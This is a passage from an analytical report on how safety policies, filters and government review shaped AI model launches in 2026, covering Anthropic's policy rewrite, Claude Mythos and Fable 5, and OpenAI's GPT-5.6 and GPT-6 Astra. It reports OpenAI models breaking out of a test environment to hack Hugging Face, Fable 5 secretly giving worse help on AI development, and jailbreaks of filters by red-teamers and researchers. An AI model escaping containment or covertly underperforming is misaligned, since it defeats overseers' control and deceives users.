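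Karnofsky's account of the pressure is valuable because he does not flatter his employer. But a company could reduce such pressure in other ways, such as letting outsiders decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Karnofsky wants more outside review, but says Anthropic has little experience with it and has had trouble finding reviewers without conflicts of interest.

He credits the old policy's success mostly to its public goals, so he believes such goals can still motivate people without the threat of a pause. Employees who miss a public goal still face embarrassment, annoyed managers and worse performance reviews. He admits these are weaker incentives than the possibility of having to stop training, but hopes more realistic goals will make up for that.

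### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act. It found that a model can spend a long time in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", where the company can no longer show that the risk is low but can't show that it is high either. The old policy required stronger safeguards at the start of this period, but Anthropic would have evidence that could convince outsiders only at the end, if ever.

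For biological weapons, the period began by May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3. In February 2026 the company still lacked compelling evidence of high risk, even after supporting a long laboratory trial. If t₁ is the date when a company can no longer show that risk is low, and t₂ the date when it can show that risk is high, a company that pauses at t₁ and waits for convincing evidence is on its own for

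t₂ − t₁

In this case the uncertainty had already lasted more than nine months. It did the business little harm, because ASL-3 was achievable and Anthropic could keep selling its models. At the next level, the same uncertainty might have kept Anthropic from training or launching the most capable models for nine months or more. Karnofsky expected that outsiders would see such a pause as a false alarm and that competitors would benefit.

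Ambiguity about whether a model is dangerous is also a good reason to wait, and the old policy made the company responsible for showing that its model was safe. Anthropic's argument depends on the further claim that a pause by one company would achieve little. Karnofsky does not rule out that such a pause could be worthwhile in some circumstances, but he doubts that anyone can define those circumstances well enough in advance to make a binding commitment.

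### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Many people outside Anthropic thought it had already made such a commitment. One critic recalled being told by Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Another argued that people had chosen jobs partly because of the promise. Critics asked why, if the commitment had always depended on competitors, employees had not said so.

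They also argued that the pause had never been a real constraint, because leaders who can amend a policy whenever they dislike what it requires will pause only if they want to at the time. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought that the new text left "almost no meaningful commitments" about releasing models, because Anthropic promises a good argument and judges that argument itself. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports that METR's policy director, Chris Painter, liked the public reports and goals but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company without a fixed limit can justify each small increase in risk.

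Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would pause alone, but replies that the company had always been able to revise the policy and that the original plan was to influence regulation, not to bring about a voluntary pause. He was surprised that critics gave so few specific examples of who had promised what and who had relied on it. The escape clause supports him on the text of the policy, but it was in a footnote, which is a poor defence if employees were telling people something much stronger.

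Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more positively. They had never thought it likely that Anthropic would pause. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause later, but they feared that this would tempt the company to understate how much risk its own models added, so they preferred an open change. They still thought the change made the release of an unacceptably risky model more likely, and that other companies might use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

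The critics are right that an amendable gate cannot hold up a launch indefinitely, but it can hold one up for as long as the amendment takes. If R is the date when leaders could get the requirement changed, then

L = max(M, min(S, R), C)

When engineers cannot finish a safeguard, R replaces S. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and it took a year, long enough to have affected several launches if a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds in that time. Narrowing the ASL-3 security standard in May 2025 took only a footnote, added six weeks after the previous version. A gate's strength therefore depends partly on how long it takes to change and how embarrassing the change would be.

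No published evidence links the rewrite to a particular launch. Some coverage connected it with Anthropic's public dispute with the Pentagon at the time over the company's red lines. Duffy and Eadicicco, in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, noted the timing but gave competition as the reason. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive had said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The dispute could have influenced the date of the announcement, but Karnofsky had started work on the change a year earlier.

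### Progress on the public goals

Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated log of changes to its roadmap, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the original wording, so outsiders can compare what the company promised with what it reports. The table shows the goals the company had completed or retired by 19 October 2026.

| Goal | Target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious security research projects | 1 April | Two projects begun by 2 April |
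| Report on how long to keep customers' data, which helps detect misuse | 1 April | Finished on 29 March |
| Study how the company could work under extreme security | 15 May, later 30 September | Broadly achieved, without matching physical security |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September | Achieved |
| Publish proposals for governments | 1 July | Achieved by 8 July |
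| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its published principles | 1 October | Partly achieved, then retired |
| Find jailbreaks better than paid outsiders do | 1 January 2027 | Achieved on 6 October 2026 |

The jailbreak result is the most impressive. Anthropic built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with outsiders on eight questions about biological weapons, each tested against three generations of filters. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the outsiders' paid programmes ran for weeks or months. Engineers who learn about a hole within two days can start fixing it much sooner, so a filter might be ready for launch earlier.

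The security study progressed less smoothly. In May Anthropic postponed the study's deadline by four and a half months so that staff could work on more ordinary security improvements. At the time it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments and planned to run some models in isolation soon. This falls well short of SL5, but some of the work that had seemed infeasible was apparently possible.

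Anthropic did less than it had planned on its goal for Claude's principles. It tested its own safety arguments less extensively than intended, and stopped routinely checking a sample of training data because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That may have been a sensible use of staff time. Anthropic had promised to try not to weaken goals simply because it could not meet them, but it also decides whether it has kept that promise. Williams and Freund had warned that the company would be assessing its own performance.

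Most of the completed goals called for a report, a prototype or a plan. The largest security goal, due by 1 July 2027, is to make a strong majority of the improvements on an internal list. Yet Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Under the old policy, a model that powerful could have triggered a pause until the weights were safe from state attackers. Anthropic can now continue and describe the shortfall in its next Risk Report, unless one of the two commitments that depend on competitors applies.

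## Claude Mythos and Fable, 2026: limited access until the filters were ready

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause, its staff began using an early version of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April, the company announced that it would not release the model to the public. Selected partners could use it to find and fix software flaws, but everyone else would have to wait for stronger safeguards. The wait lasted nine weeks, until Anthropic launched a related model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June.

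According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partner programme began with 11 outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 others that look after important software. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) put the total at about 150 by June.

Anthropic restricted the model because it was extremely good at hacking, and those skills are as useful to criminals as to the people who repair software. In a few weeks it had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to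 take complete control of a machine.

### A restriction the policy did not require

Anthropic said in a footnote to Mythos Preview's system card that its decision not to release the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under the new policy, the company assessed the model for chemical and biological weapons, misalignment and automated research, but not for hacking. It concluded that catastrophic risk in the areas it assessed was low. OpenAI's framework does cover hacking. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in February OpenAI rated a model High in that field for the first time.

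Anthropic's leaders therefore chose the restriction themselves and could have lifted it without amending the policy. They also set no threshold the safeguards had to meet. In April the company wanted "progress" on filters that would block the model's most dangerous outputs, and in June it judged them robust enough. Engineers who wanted more time could cite a public promise but no written requirement. Still, breaking that promise would have been embarrassing, because Anthropic had just told many of the world's largest technology companies how dangerous the model was.

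The policy did require filters against biological weapons, and Anthropic applied them even to its partners.

Anthropic's own staff had a much shorter wait. For the first time, the company reviewed a model's alignment before widespread internal use, but the review took only 24 hours. The company found problems in its safety processes only after staff were using the model.

### Trying the filters on a weaker model

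Anthropic planned to test its new hacking filters on a less dangerous model first, and did so with Claude Opus 4.7, released the week after the Glasswing announcement. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* describes the model as the first in this plan. The previous model, Opus 4.6, had no filters that blocked hacking requests. Anthropic had also experimented during training with ways to make Opus 4.7 worse at hacking.

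| Model | Announced | Who could use it | Treatment of risky hacking requests | Price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | Selected partners | Allowed for defensive work | $25 / $125 after free credits |
| Opus 4.7 | The following week | Everyone | Blocked | $5 / $25 |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | Everyone | Passed to a weaker model | $10 / $50 |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | Selected partners | Allowed for defensive work | $10 / $50 |

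A trial like this gives engineers information that they can't get in a laboratory. Customers' ordinary work shows which harmless requests the filters catch, and attacks show where the filters fail. An attacker who gets through also gains less, because the model behind the filter is weaker.

Opus 4.7 tested the approach rather than the finished product. The filters on Fable 5 covered more kinds of request and handled them differently.

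### How Fable 5 handles a flagged request

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, classifiers look for three kinds of request to Fable 5. When they find one, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. If the classifier is wrong, this does less damage than a refusal because the user still gets a competent reply. Anthropic could therefore make the classifiers broad.

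The hacking classifiers cover the whole course of an attack, from scouting a target to moving through its network. The biology and chemistry classifiers are broader still. Anthropic's 2025 filters blocked a narrow set of questions about weapons, but the company was no longer certain that this was enough. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill could help both gene therapists and someone designing a dangerous virus. For now, Opus 4.8 answers most biology and chemistry requests. The third group of classifiers screens for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a rival.

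Anthropic reported that the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Many of the people affected were probably innocent. Suppose the filters flag 50,000 out of a million sessions, and 1,000 of the million are dangerous. Even if the filters catch every dangerous session, they also divert 49,000 harmless ones. The rate also varies widely between customers, since a biologist will run into the filters far more often than a novelist.

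Many of these errors were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to catch some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. An attacker who finds a small gap in the classifiers may then still fail to get a dangerous request through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Dianne Penn, a head of product management at the company, called the approach "deliberately more conservative" and expected fewer wrongly diverted requests over time.

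Anthropic also began to keep all traffic with its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and through other companies' platforms. A classifier that checks one exchange at a time can miss an attack spread across many requests. Staff can look for such patterns in the stored data, and for requests that the filters diverted wrongly. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data, to log every time a person looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

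At launch, one of Fable 5's safeguards made it give deliberately worse help with building advanced AI without telling the user. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that developers were furious and that Anthropic quickly changed the system to refuse such requests openly or pass them to the weaker model. The article also objected that the limit could hinder Anthropic's competitors, which would benefit the company more directly than the other filters do.

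### How well the filters held

Anthropic paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. Other outside testers also found none that worked for long hacking tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first attempt. Another outside partner tried single harmful requests, some disguised with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none.

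These results are encouraging, but red-teamers had spent several thousand hours attacking an early prototype of Anthropic's first classifiers. Hacking skills are also worth money, so criminals have more reason to persist than most volunteers. The institute made progress in a short test and might have found a complete jailbreak with more time. Anthropic itself described breaking the hacking safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

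Three days after the launch, the US government restricted foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned that Amazon researchers could get past the filters and have Fable 5 find flaws in software. In one case the model also wrote code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

Anthropic said that much weaker models could do the same things and that the researchers had only got into the safety margin. Its engineers still trained a classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also caught more harmless coding requests. Fable 5 had been taken off sale even though its filters were ready by Anthropic's own standard. It returned on 1 July, the day after the government lifted its controls.

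### Whether the filters set the June date

*Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Penn told Fortune Anthropic was launching Fable 5 in June largely because it felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place". *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October that the company had Mythos-class models in February and waited until June for stronger safeguards against hacking. He thought Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting. He was defending the company's safety record against a critic at the time, so he had a reason to emphasise the sacrifice.

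Anthropic's staffing decisions are the best evidence for both statements. In the month before launch, it moved people from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the hacking safeguards. Managers rarely take people off other work to speed up a task that isn't delaying anything. Anthropic also accepted overly broad filters so that it could launch sooner, which would have made little sense if it had expected to wait another month for something else.

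Executives might also have chosen the June date first and added staff to finish the filters by then. In that case, finishing a week early would not have brought the launch forward, even though the work was urgent. No published account gives an earlier planned launch date that Anthropic missed.

Amodei's figure of four months for the delay is harder to accept. Anthropic never released the February model to the public. The model behind Fable 5 was a later one, Mythos 5, which was about as capable as Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, at a 60% lower price. Anthropic may have been waiting for this cheaper model as well as for the filters. If, for example, engineers finished the model on 20 May and the filters on 9 June, and there was enough computing capacity by then, the filters would have delayed the launch by 20 days. The remaining months would have gone into building a model that Anthropic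 could afford to sell widely.

### Computing capacity and price

There is good evidence that Mythos Preview was too expensive for a general launch. In March, Anthropic accidentally left a draft announcement where anyone could read it. According to the draft, the model was "very expensive" to serve, and the company would make it "much more efficient before any general release". The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* and The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model Claude Mythos with dramatically higher scores* both quoted these phrases. Anthropic's annualised sales had more than doubled to $19 billion in two months, and it already had too few servers for its existing customers, which had made Claude less reliable.

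Sceptics therefore suspected that safety was an excuse for a shortage of computers. *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reported in May that the accusation was growing louder, and that Anthropic said its motive was purely safety. The system card attributes the decision only "largely" to the model's hacking skills. That fits the leaked draft better than a pure safety motive does, since the draft gave both cost and the danger of hacking as reasons for a slow start.

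Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June even though capacity was still short, which weakens the capacity explanation. It included the model in subscriptions for only two weeks, after which subscribers would have to pay for what they used until there was enough capacity to restore it. Anthropic could also have rationed access or charged more in April. At five times the price of Opus, Mythos Preview might not have attracted more customers than Anthropic could serve.

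The two explanations are compatible. In April the filters and the cheaper model were probably both unfinished, so even perfect filters might not have been enough for a normal public launch. By June Anthropic had a model it could sell for much less, and the rush to strengthen the filters suggests they had become the last major task, or close to it.

### Publicity and time for repairs

Calling a model too dangerous to sell is also good advertising for it. *Behold Mythos!* mentions observers who saw Anthropic's warnings as an attempt to convince the market that the company had the most powerful technology. Lee noted that some outside analysis had found the model less fearsome than claimed. Anthropic also had investors to impress, because it had confidentially filed to list its shares just over a week before it launched Fable 5.

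This could explain why the company sought so much publicity in April, and perhaps why it wanted a major product out in June, but it is a poor explanation for the nine weeks in between. Anthropic already had ample attention by mid-April, and every further week without a public model cost it sales.

From the beginning, one of Anthropic's stated reasons for limiting access was to give defenders time. Nolan reported that the leaked draft promised them "a head start" on hackers with similar tools. Repairs take time, and even after a developer publishes a fix, attackers can study the flaw and attack machines whose owners have not installed it. Axios reported that Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in Windows.

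But the repairs probably did not set the June date. Anthropic expected that defending the world's software might take years, and it never said how many repairs had to be made before release. It had promised a public report on the programme's results within 90 days, by 6 July, and launched Fable 5 almost four weeks before that deadline. If the filters work, the head start can also continue after the public launch, because ordinary users still can't get the hacking skills. Rivals were likely to end it eventually. By October, according to Constantin, Anthropic considered the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly as good as Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

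### What limited access does to an engineer's veto

If a company must finish every safeguard before releasing a model to anyone, one unfinished filter can keep it from earning anything from the model. Limited release makes such delays much less costly. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview from February, and some partners had it for several weeks before the April announcement. Anthropic offered partners up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay full price.

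If a public launch would be worth G a week, and limited access and internal use are already worth P a week, then waiting w weeks costs

w × (G − P)

If G is $100 million and P is $30 million, a nine-week wait costs $630 million instead of $900 million. The more a company gains from a model before its public launch, the less it loses by waiting for the filters, and the less pressure its executives feel to add people to the filter team.

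Safety staff can also benefit when a delay loses the company less money. Karnofsky says the threat of a pause under Anthropic's old policy had created pressure to find that models were not dangerous. With Mythos Preview, executives could publicly announce the danger and still use the model and sell it to large companies. They had less reason to dispute the testers' findings or demand that engineers approve a weak filter. Engineers may get more time under limited release, even though their refusal to approve a launch has less influence.

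The fallback to Opus 4.8 reduces their influence further. Telling a vaccine researcher from a would-be weapon maker is difficult, and engineers could reasonably have asked for months to improve the biology filter. Anthropic could release Fable to everyone else without making them wait for that filter, because it could send nearly all biology requests to the weaker model until the better filter was ready. Anthropic said its priority was to release Fable safely "as soon as we could, even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

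Anthropic has since divided access more finely. It planned to give selected biology researchers a version without the biology filters, and in October it introduced three levels of access for security professionals. A model released this way has a separate launch date for each group of customers and each sensitive subject. An engineer who finishes a filter late can still delay one of those dates, but the delay may affect few customers. In June, Penn had no clear timeline for giving more customers access to Mythos 5.

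## GPT-5.6, 2026: a launch postponed after government concerns

On 26 June 2026, two weeks after US restrictions took Claude Fable 5 off the market, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners because the government had asked it to start with a limited release. The public launch followed on 9 July.

Officials had intervened after the launch of Fable 5. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model in advance. The request to OpenAI came from the White House offices for cyber policy and science policy. A source told Axios that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities and that the administration wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve the model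 first.

The Information reported that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. OpenAI executives told WIRED that the company had sent officials a list of customers and got feedback on it, but the executives could not share details of how the White House decided (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*).

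OpenAI complied, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and people defending computer networks. The company accepted the limits as the best route to a broad release within weeks. It also gave a safety reason for the "phased release", saying that tests could not capture every way that people might use the model. Altman's message to staff suggests that OpenAI would have preferred to move faster, although a reader who saw only the safety explanation would think it had chosen to go slowly.

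### Whether the safeguards changed

OpenAI published a system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards, for each of the two releases. It treated all three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) as High capability in hacking and in biology and chemistry in both cards, so its framework required adequate safeguards before anyone outside the company could use the models.

The filters had the same design in June and July. A fast classifier picks out conversations about hacking or dangerous biology, and a second model reasons about each one and blocks the answer if it is too risky. Sol and Terra, the two stronger models, have an additional check that monitors their internal signals as they write. If the signals suggest a harmful answer, the system pauses the text until another check decides whether to block it.

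The table compares OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) with OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which accompanied the public launch.

| | Limited release, 26 June | Public launch, 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for | The preview period | General availability |
| Risky biology test cases caught | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Risky hacking test cases caught | 81.6% | 80.6% |
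| Success rate of the best automated jailbreak, before and after repairs | 10%, then 0% | 10%, then 0% |
| Results from outside red-teamers | No details | All findings from four private firms dealt with |
| Results from the UK AI Security Institute's attacks | No details | Universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round |

Before the limited release, OpenAI had done its largest search for jailbreaks, using more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips, equivalent to 1,000 of them running for a month. The filters' detection rates changed little afterwards.

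Some safeguards improved during the 13 days. The four private firms had access from 3 June and attacked the system for more than a month, including during the preview. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found. In July, OpenAI reported that Sol's hacking safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. It has not said how much of that increase came after 26 June.

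The UK institute's results were much less reassuring. Its testers often needed only hours to find a universal jailbreak, and some of these jailbreaks worked for long tasks such as finding a software flaw and writing an attack for it. OpenAI's safety argument, like Anthropic's for Opus 4, relies on an attacker having to get past the filters many times, but a universal jailbreak that works on the first step of an attack will probably work on the rest. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected to find similar ones.

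OpenAI therefore changed its safeguards mainly by repairing them, and the two system cards do not show that a missing protection became ready in early July. The government's position changed more clearly. On 7 July, a source told Axios that OpenAI had a "green light" after tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), OpenAI announced that night that the public launch would take place two days later.

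If G is the date when the government drops its objection, the launch date becomes

L = max(M, S, C, G)

The model was ready by 26 June, and OpenAI mentioned limited computing capacity only for an especially fast version of Sol. That day it also said its safeguards were built to deliver the models "safely and at scale, around the world", which suggests that it considered them ready for the public. If they were ready, the government caused the whole 13-day delay. If OpenAI would have waited to finish its repairs anyway, and they took until 6 July, the government added only three days. The first explanation fits OpenAI's objections better, but the UK institute's findings would have been a good reason to wait even if the White House had not called.

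### The June order and the review it created

President Donald Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June. It told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers of such models may give the government access for up to 30 days before release. Mondaq reports that the administration had earlier considered 90 days.

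Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that the 30 days come before the release to selected partners. The public may therefore have to wait longer than 30 days. If officials took the full 30 days and partners then had exclusive access for 13 days, as with GPT-5.6, the public launch would come 43 days after the developer handed over the model.

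According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order does not authorise any mandatory licence, clearance or permit for releasing a model. When reporters described OpenAI as having received a green light, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing was entirely up to companies.

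The order creates no licence requirement, but it leaves the government's other powers in place, including export controls. The Commerce Department used those controls against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. OpenAI received its request less than two weeks later, while Fable 5 was still offline. It could legally have refused, but it had just seen what officials could do to a company's main product. The Mondaq legal analysis predicted that participation would be nearly compulsory in practice, because companies that stayed out would risk reputational damage and closer national security scrutiny.

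GPT-5.6 went through an improvised version of this process because the voluntary framework did not exist yet. The White House finished the framework in early August and told selected companies about it privately. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) says it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either term. Open-weight models are exempt, although nobody can recall them after release. Officials from several agencies take part in each review, and the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who opens them. The government encouraged companies to submit versions close to the final product.

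Fortune (2026) reported that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the process covers, and that the companies at the White House meeting agreed to this. The threshold is classified, and officials share it with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore can't tell what result would lead officials to ask for a delay, or how a company could satisfy them.

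### What the law requires when safeguards are late

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they launch a new model. The act does not define adequate safeguards, and it gives no official the power to approve or block a launch.

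The law does make a company's own promises enforceable. If OpenAI launched a High model without the safeguards in its framework, the state's attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation, which is little compared with the income from a flagship model. OpenAI could also relax the framework first, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Two other provisions may help safety staff more. A company may not make materially false statements about whether it follows its framework, so executives take a legal risk if they announce that a filter is ready when their engineers have told them otherwise. The act also protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger, to the authorities. How much these provisions help depends on enforcement. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust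 but Verify*, expect California's choices in implementing the act to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators then agreed on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. Under the amended act, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect in January 2027, so it did not apply to GPT-5.6. Congress could override such state laws. Pillsbury, a law firm, described a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would temporarily displace some state rules on AI.

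The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the strictest of the three on launches. Companies sign it voluntarily, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory promises to go ahead with a model only if it judges the systemic risks (large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons) to be acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and reassess the model, and hold back, restrict or withdraw it as necessary. The company sets the standard for "acceptable" and judges whether the model meets it, so it has much the same discretion as under its own framework.

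Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026, a few weeks after GPT-5.6 went on sale. The Commission does not approve models before launch. Of the three, only the AI Act lets an official keep a model off the market for inadequate safeguards, and only in Europe.

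### How often regulation has delayed models in Europe

European rules had already delayed some launches, though mostly for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The EU received 11% of these later than the United States or not at all, and the UK 7%. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

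The researchers found 68 cases and used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each. They tentatively named regulation as the main cause, though not always the only one, in 56 cases (82%). Nine others had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing capacity or missing language support. Data protection law was the most common regulatory obstacle, especially the rules on training models with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but throughout the period the Commission could not yet enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models.

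These figures show that companies do hold back products when the law gives them a reason to. In most of these cases, the staff with influence were probably privacy lawyers rather than the engineers who build misuse filters. The study also measures only how far Europe lagged behind the United States, so it would miss a safeguard that delayed a model equally everywhere. It would also miss a postponement like that of GPT-5.6, even if the data had continued into July. For the first five months of 2026, GovAI found no publicly released model that reached Europe late, and it suggested that American national security policy might now be the greater obstacle.

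### Whether a reviewer helps the engineers or replaces them

An outside reviewer can make a launch depend on the engineers' evidence. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions about GPT-5.6. Executives who wanted a quick release needed those experts to be convincing, and engineers who had tested the filters thoroughly would have had better answers.

Fable 5 is a clearer example. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the government restricted the model because of a particular jailbreak and lifted the restrictions after Anthropic's engineers had dealt with it. If the repair had taken another week, the model would probably have stayed offline longer.

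Neither OpenAI nor the government has named a flaw in GPT-5.6 that OpenAI had to fix or a test it had to pass. Engineers can work faster to meet a known standard, but they can do little when an official wants another agency to examine the model. Unless officials privately gave OpenAI a list of repairs, the release date depended mostly on those officials rather than on the engineers.

The engineers may still have gained time. If a government review lasts 30 days and a filter needs another 20 days of work, finishing the filter doesn't delay the launch, and nobody has to persuade an executive to wait. But the company also has less reason to pay for finishing the filter early. Once the review ends, engineers who want more time have a weaker case, because executives can reply that the government has no objection. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 even though the UK institute had broken the model's hacking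 safeguards in every round and expected to break them again. In August, OpenAI itself decided to slow its next major model, Astra, and then informed the administration.

A reviewer also needs to be independent and to have access to the models. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the White House had asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre, which appears to be CAISI under a new name, to report informally to a White House office. Pressure from that office could delay a safe model or speed up the release of a dangerous one, regardless of the engineers' test results. The UK institute, which produced the most damaging published evidence about GPT-5.6's safeguards, may lose its access altogether. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither company would give the institute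 its new models to test.

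## GPT-6 Astra, 2026: training and release slowed until protections were ready

The US government had influenced the release date of GPT-5.6, but OpenAI slowed its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, on its own initiative. It paused part of the model's training, held back its largest planned training run, and released Astra on 3 September 2026, some weeks late. OpenAI's framework required stronger protections for a model this good at hacking, but the slowdown began before the company had found that Astra might be that capable.

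### From the July incident to the September launch

In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says Astra was not involved. OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet, then decided one by one which could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for doing tasks well, for two weeks. This second pause applied to models that OpenAI planned to release and halted some of Astra's training.

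| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused risky research runs, and paused reinforcement learning on upcoming models for two weeks |
| Early August | Told a security conference that it was deliberately slowing research |
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might have Critical hacking ability, and paused Astra work that fell short of new security rules |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned run and many other jobs were still on hold |
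| 28 August | Restarted the largest run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra to selected organisations |

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached its conclusion about Astra's hacking ability after several days of tests, the night before announcing it. On launch day, OpenAI promised paying ChatGPT customers and software developers access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

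OpenAI had not published a launch date for Astra, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how long the delay was. On 1 September, a spokesperson told reporters only that the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*). The launch was two days away, but the company still declined to say when the model would come out, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

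### What makes a model Critical

Under OpenAI's framework, a model counts as Critical in hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and write working attacks for them without human help. It also counts if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High.

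OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised the model for safety but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

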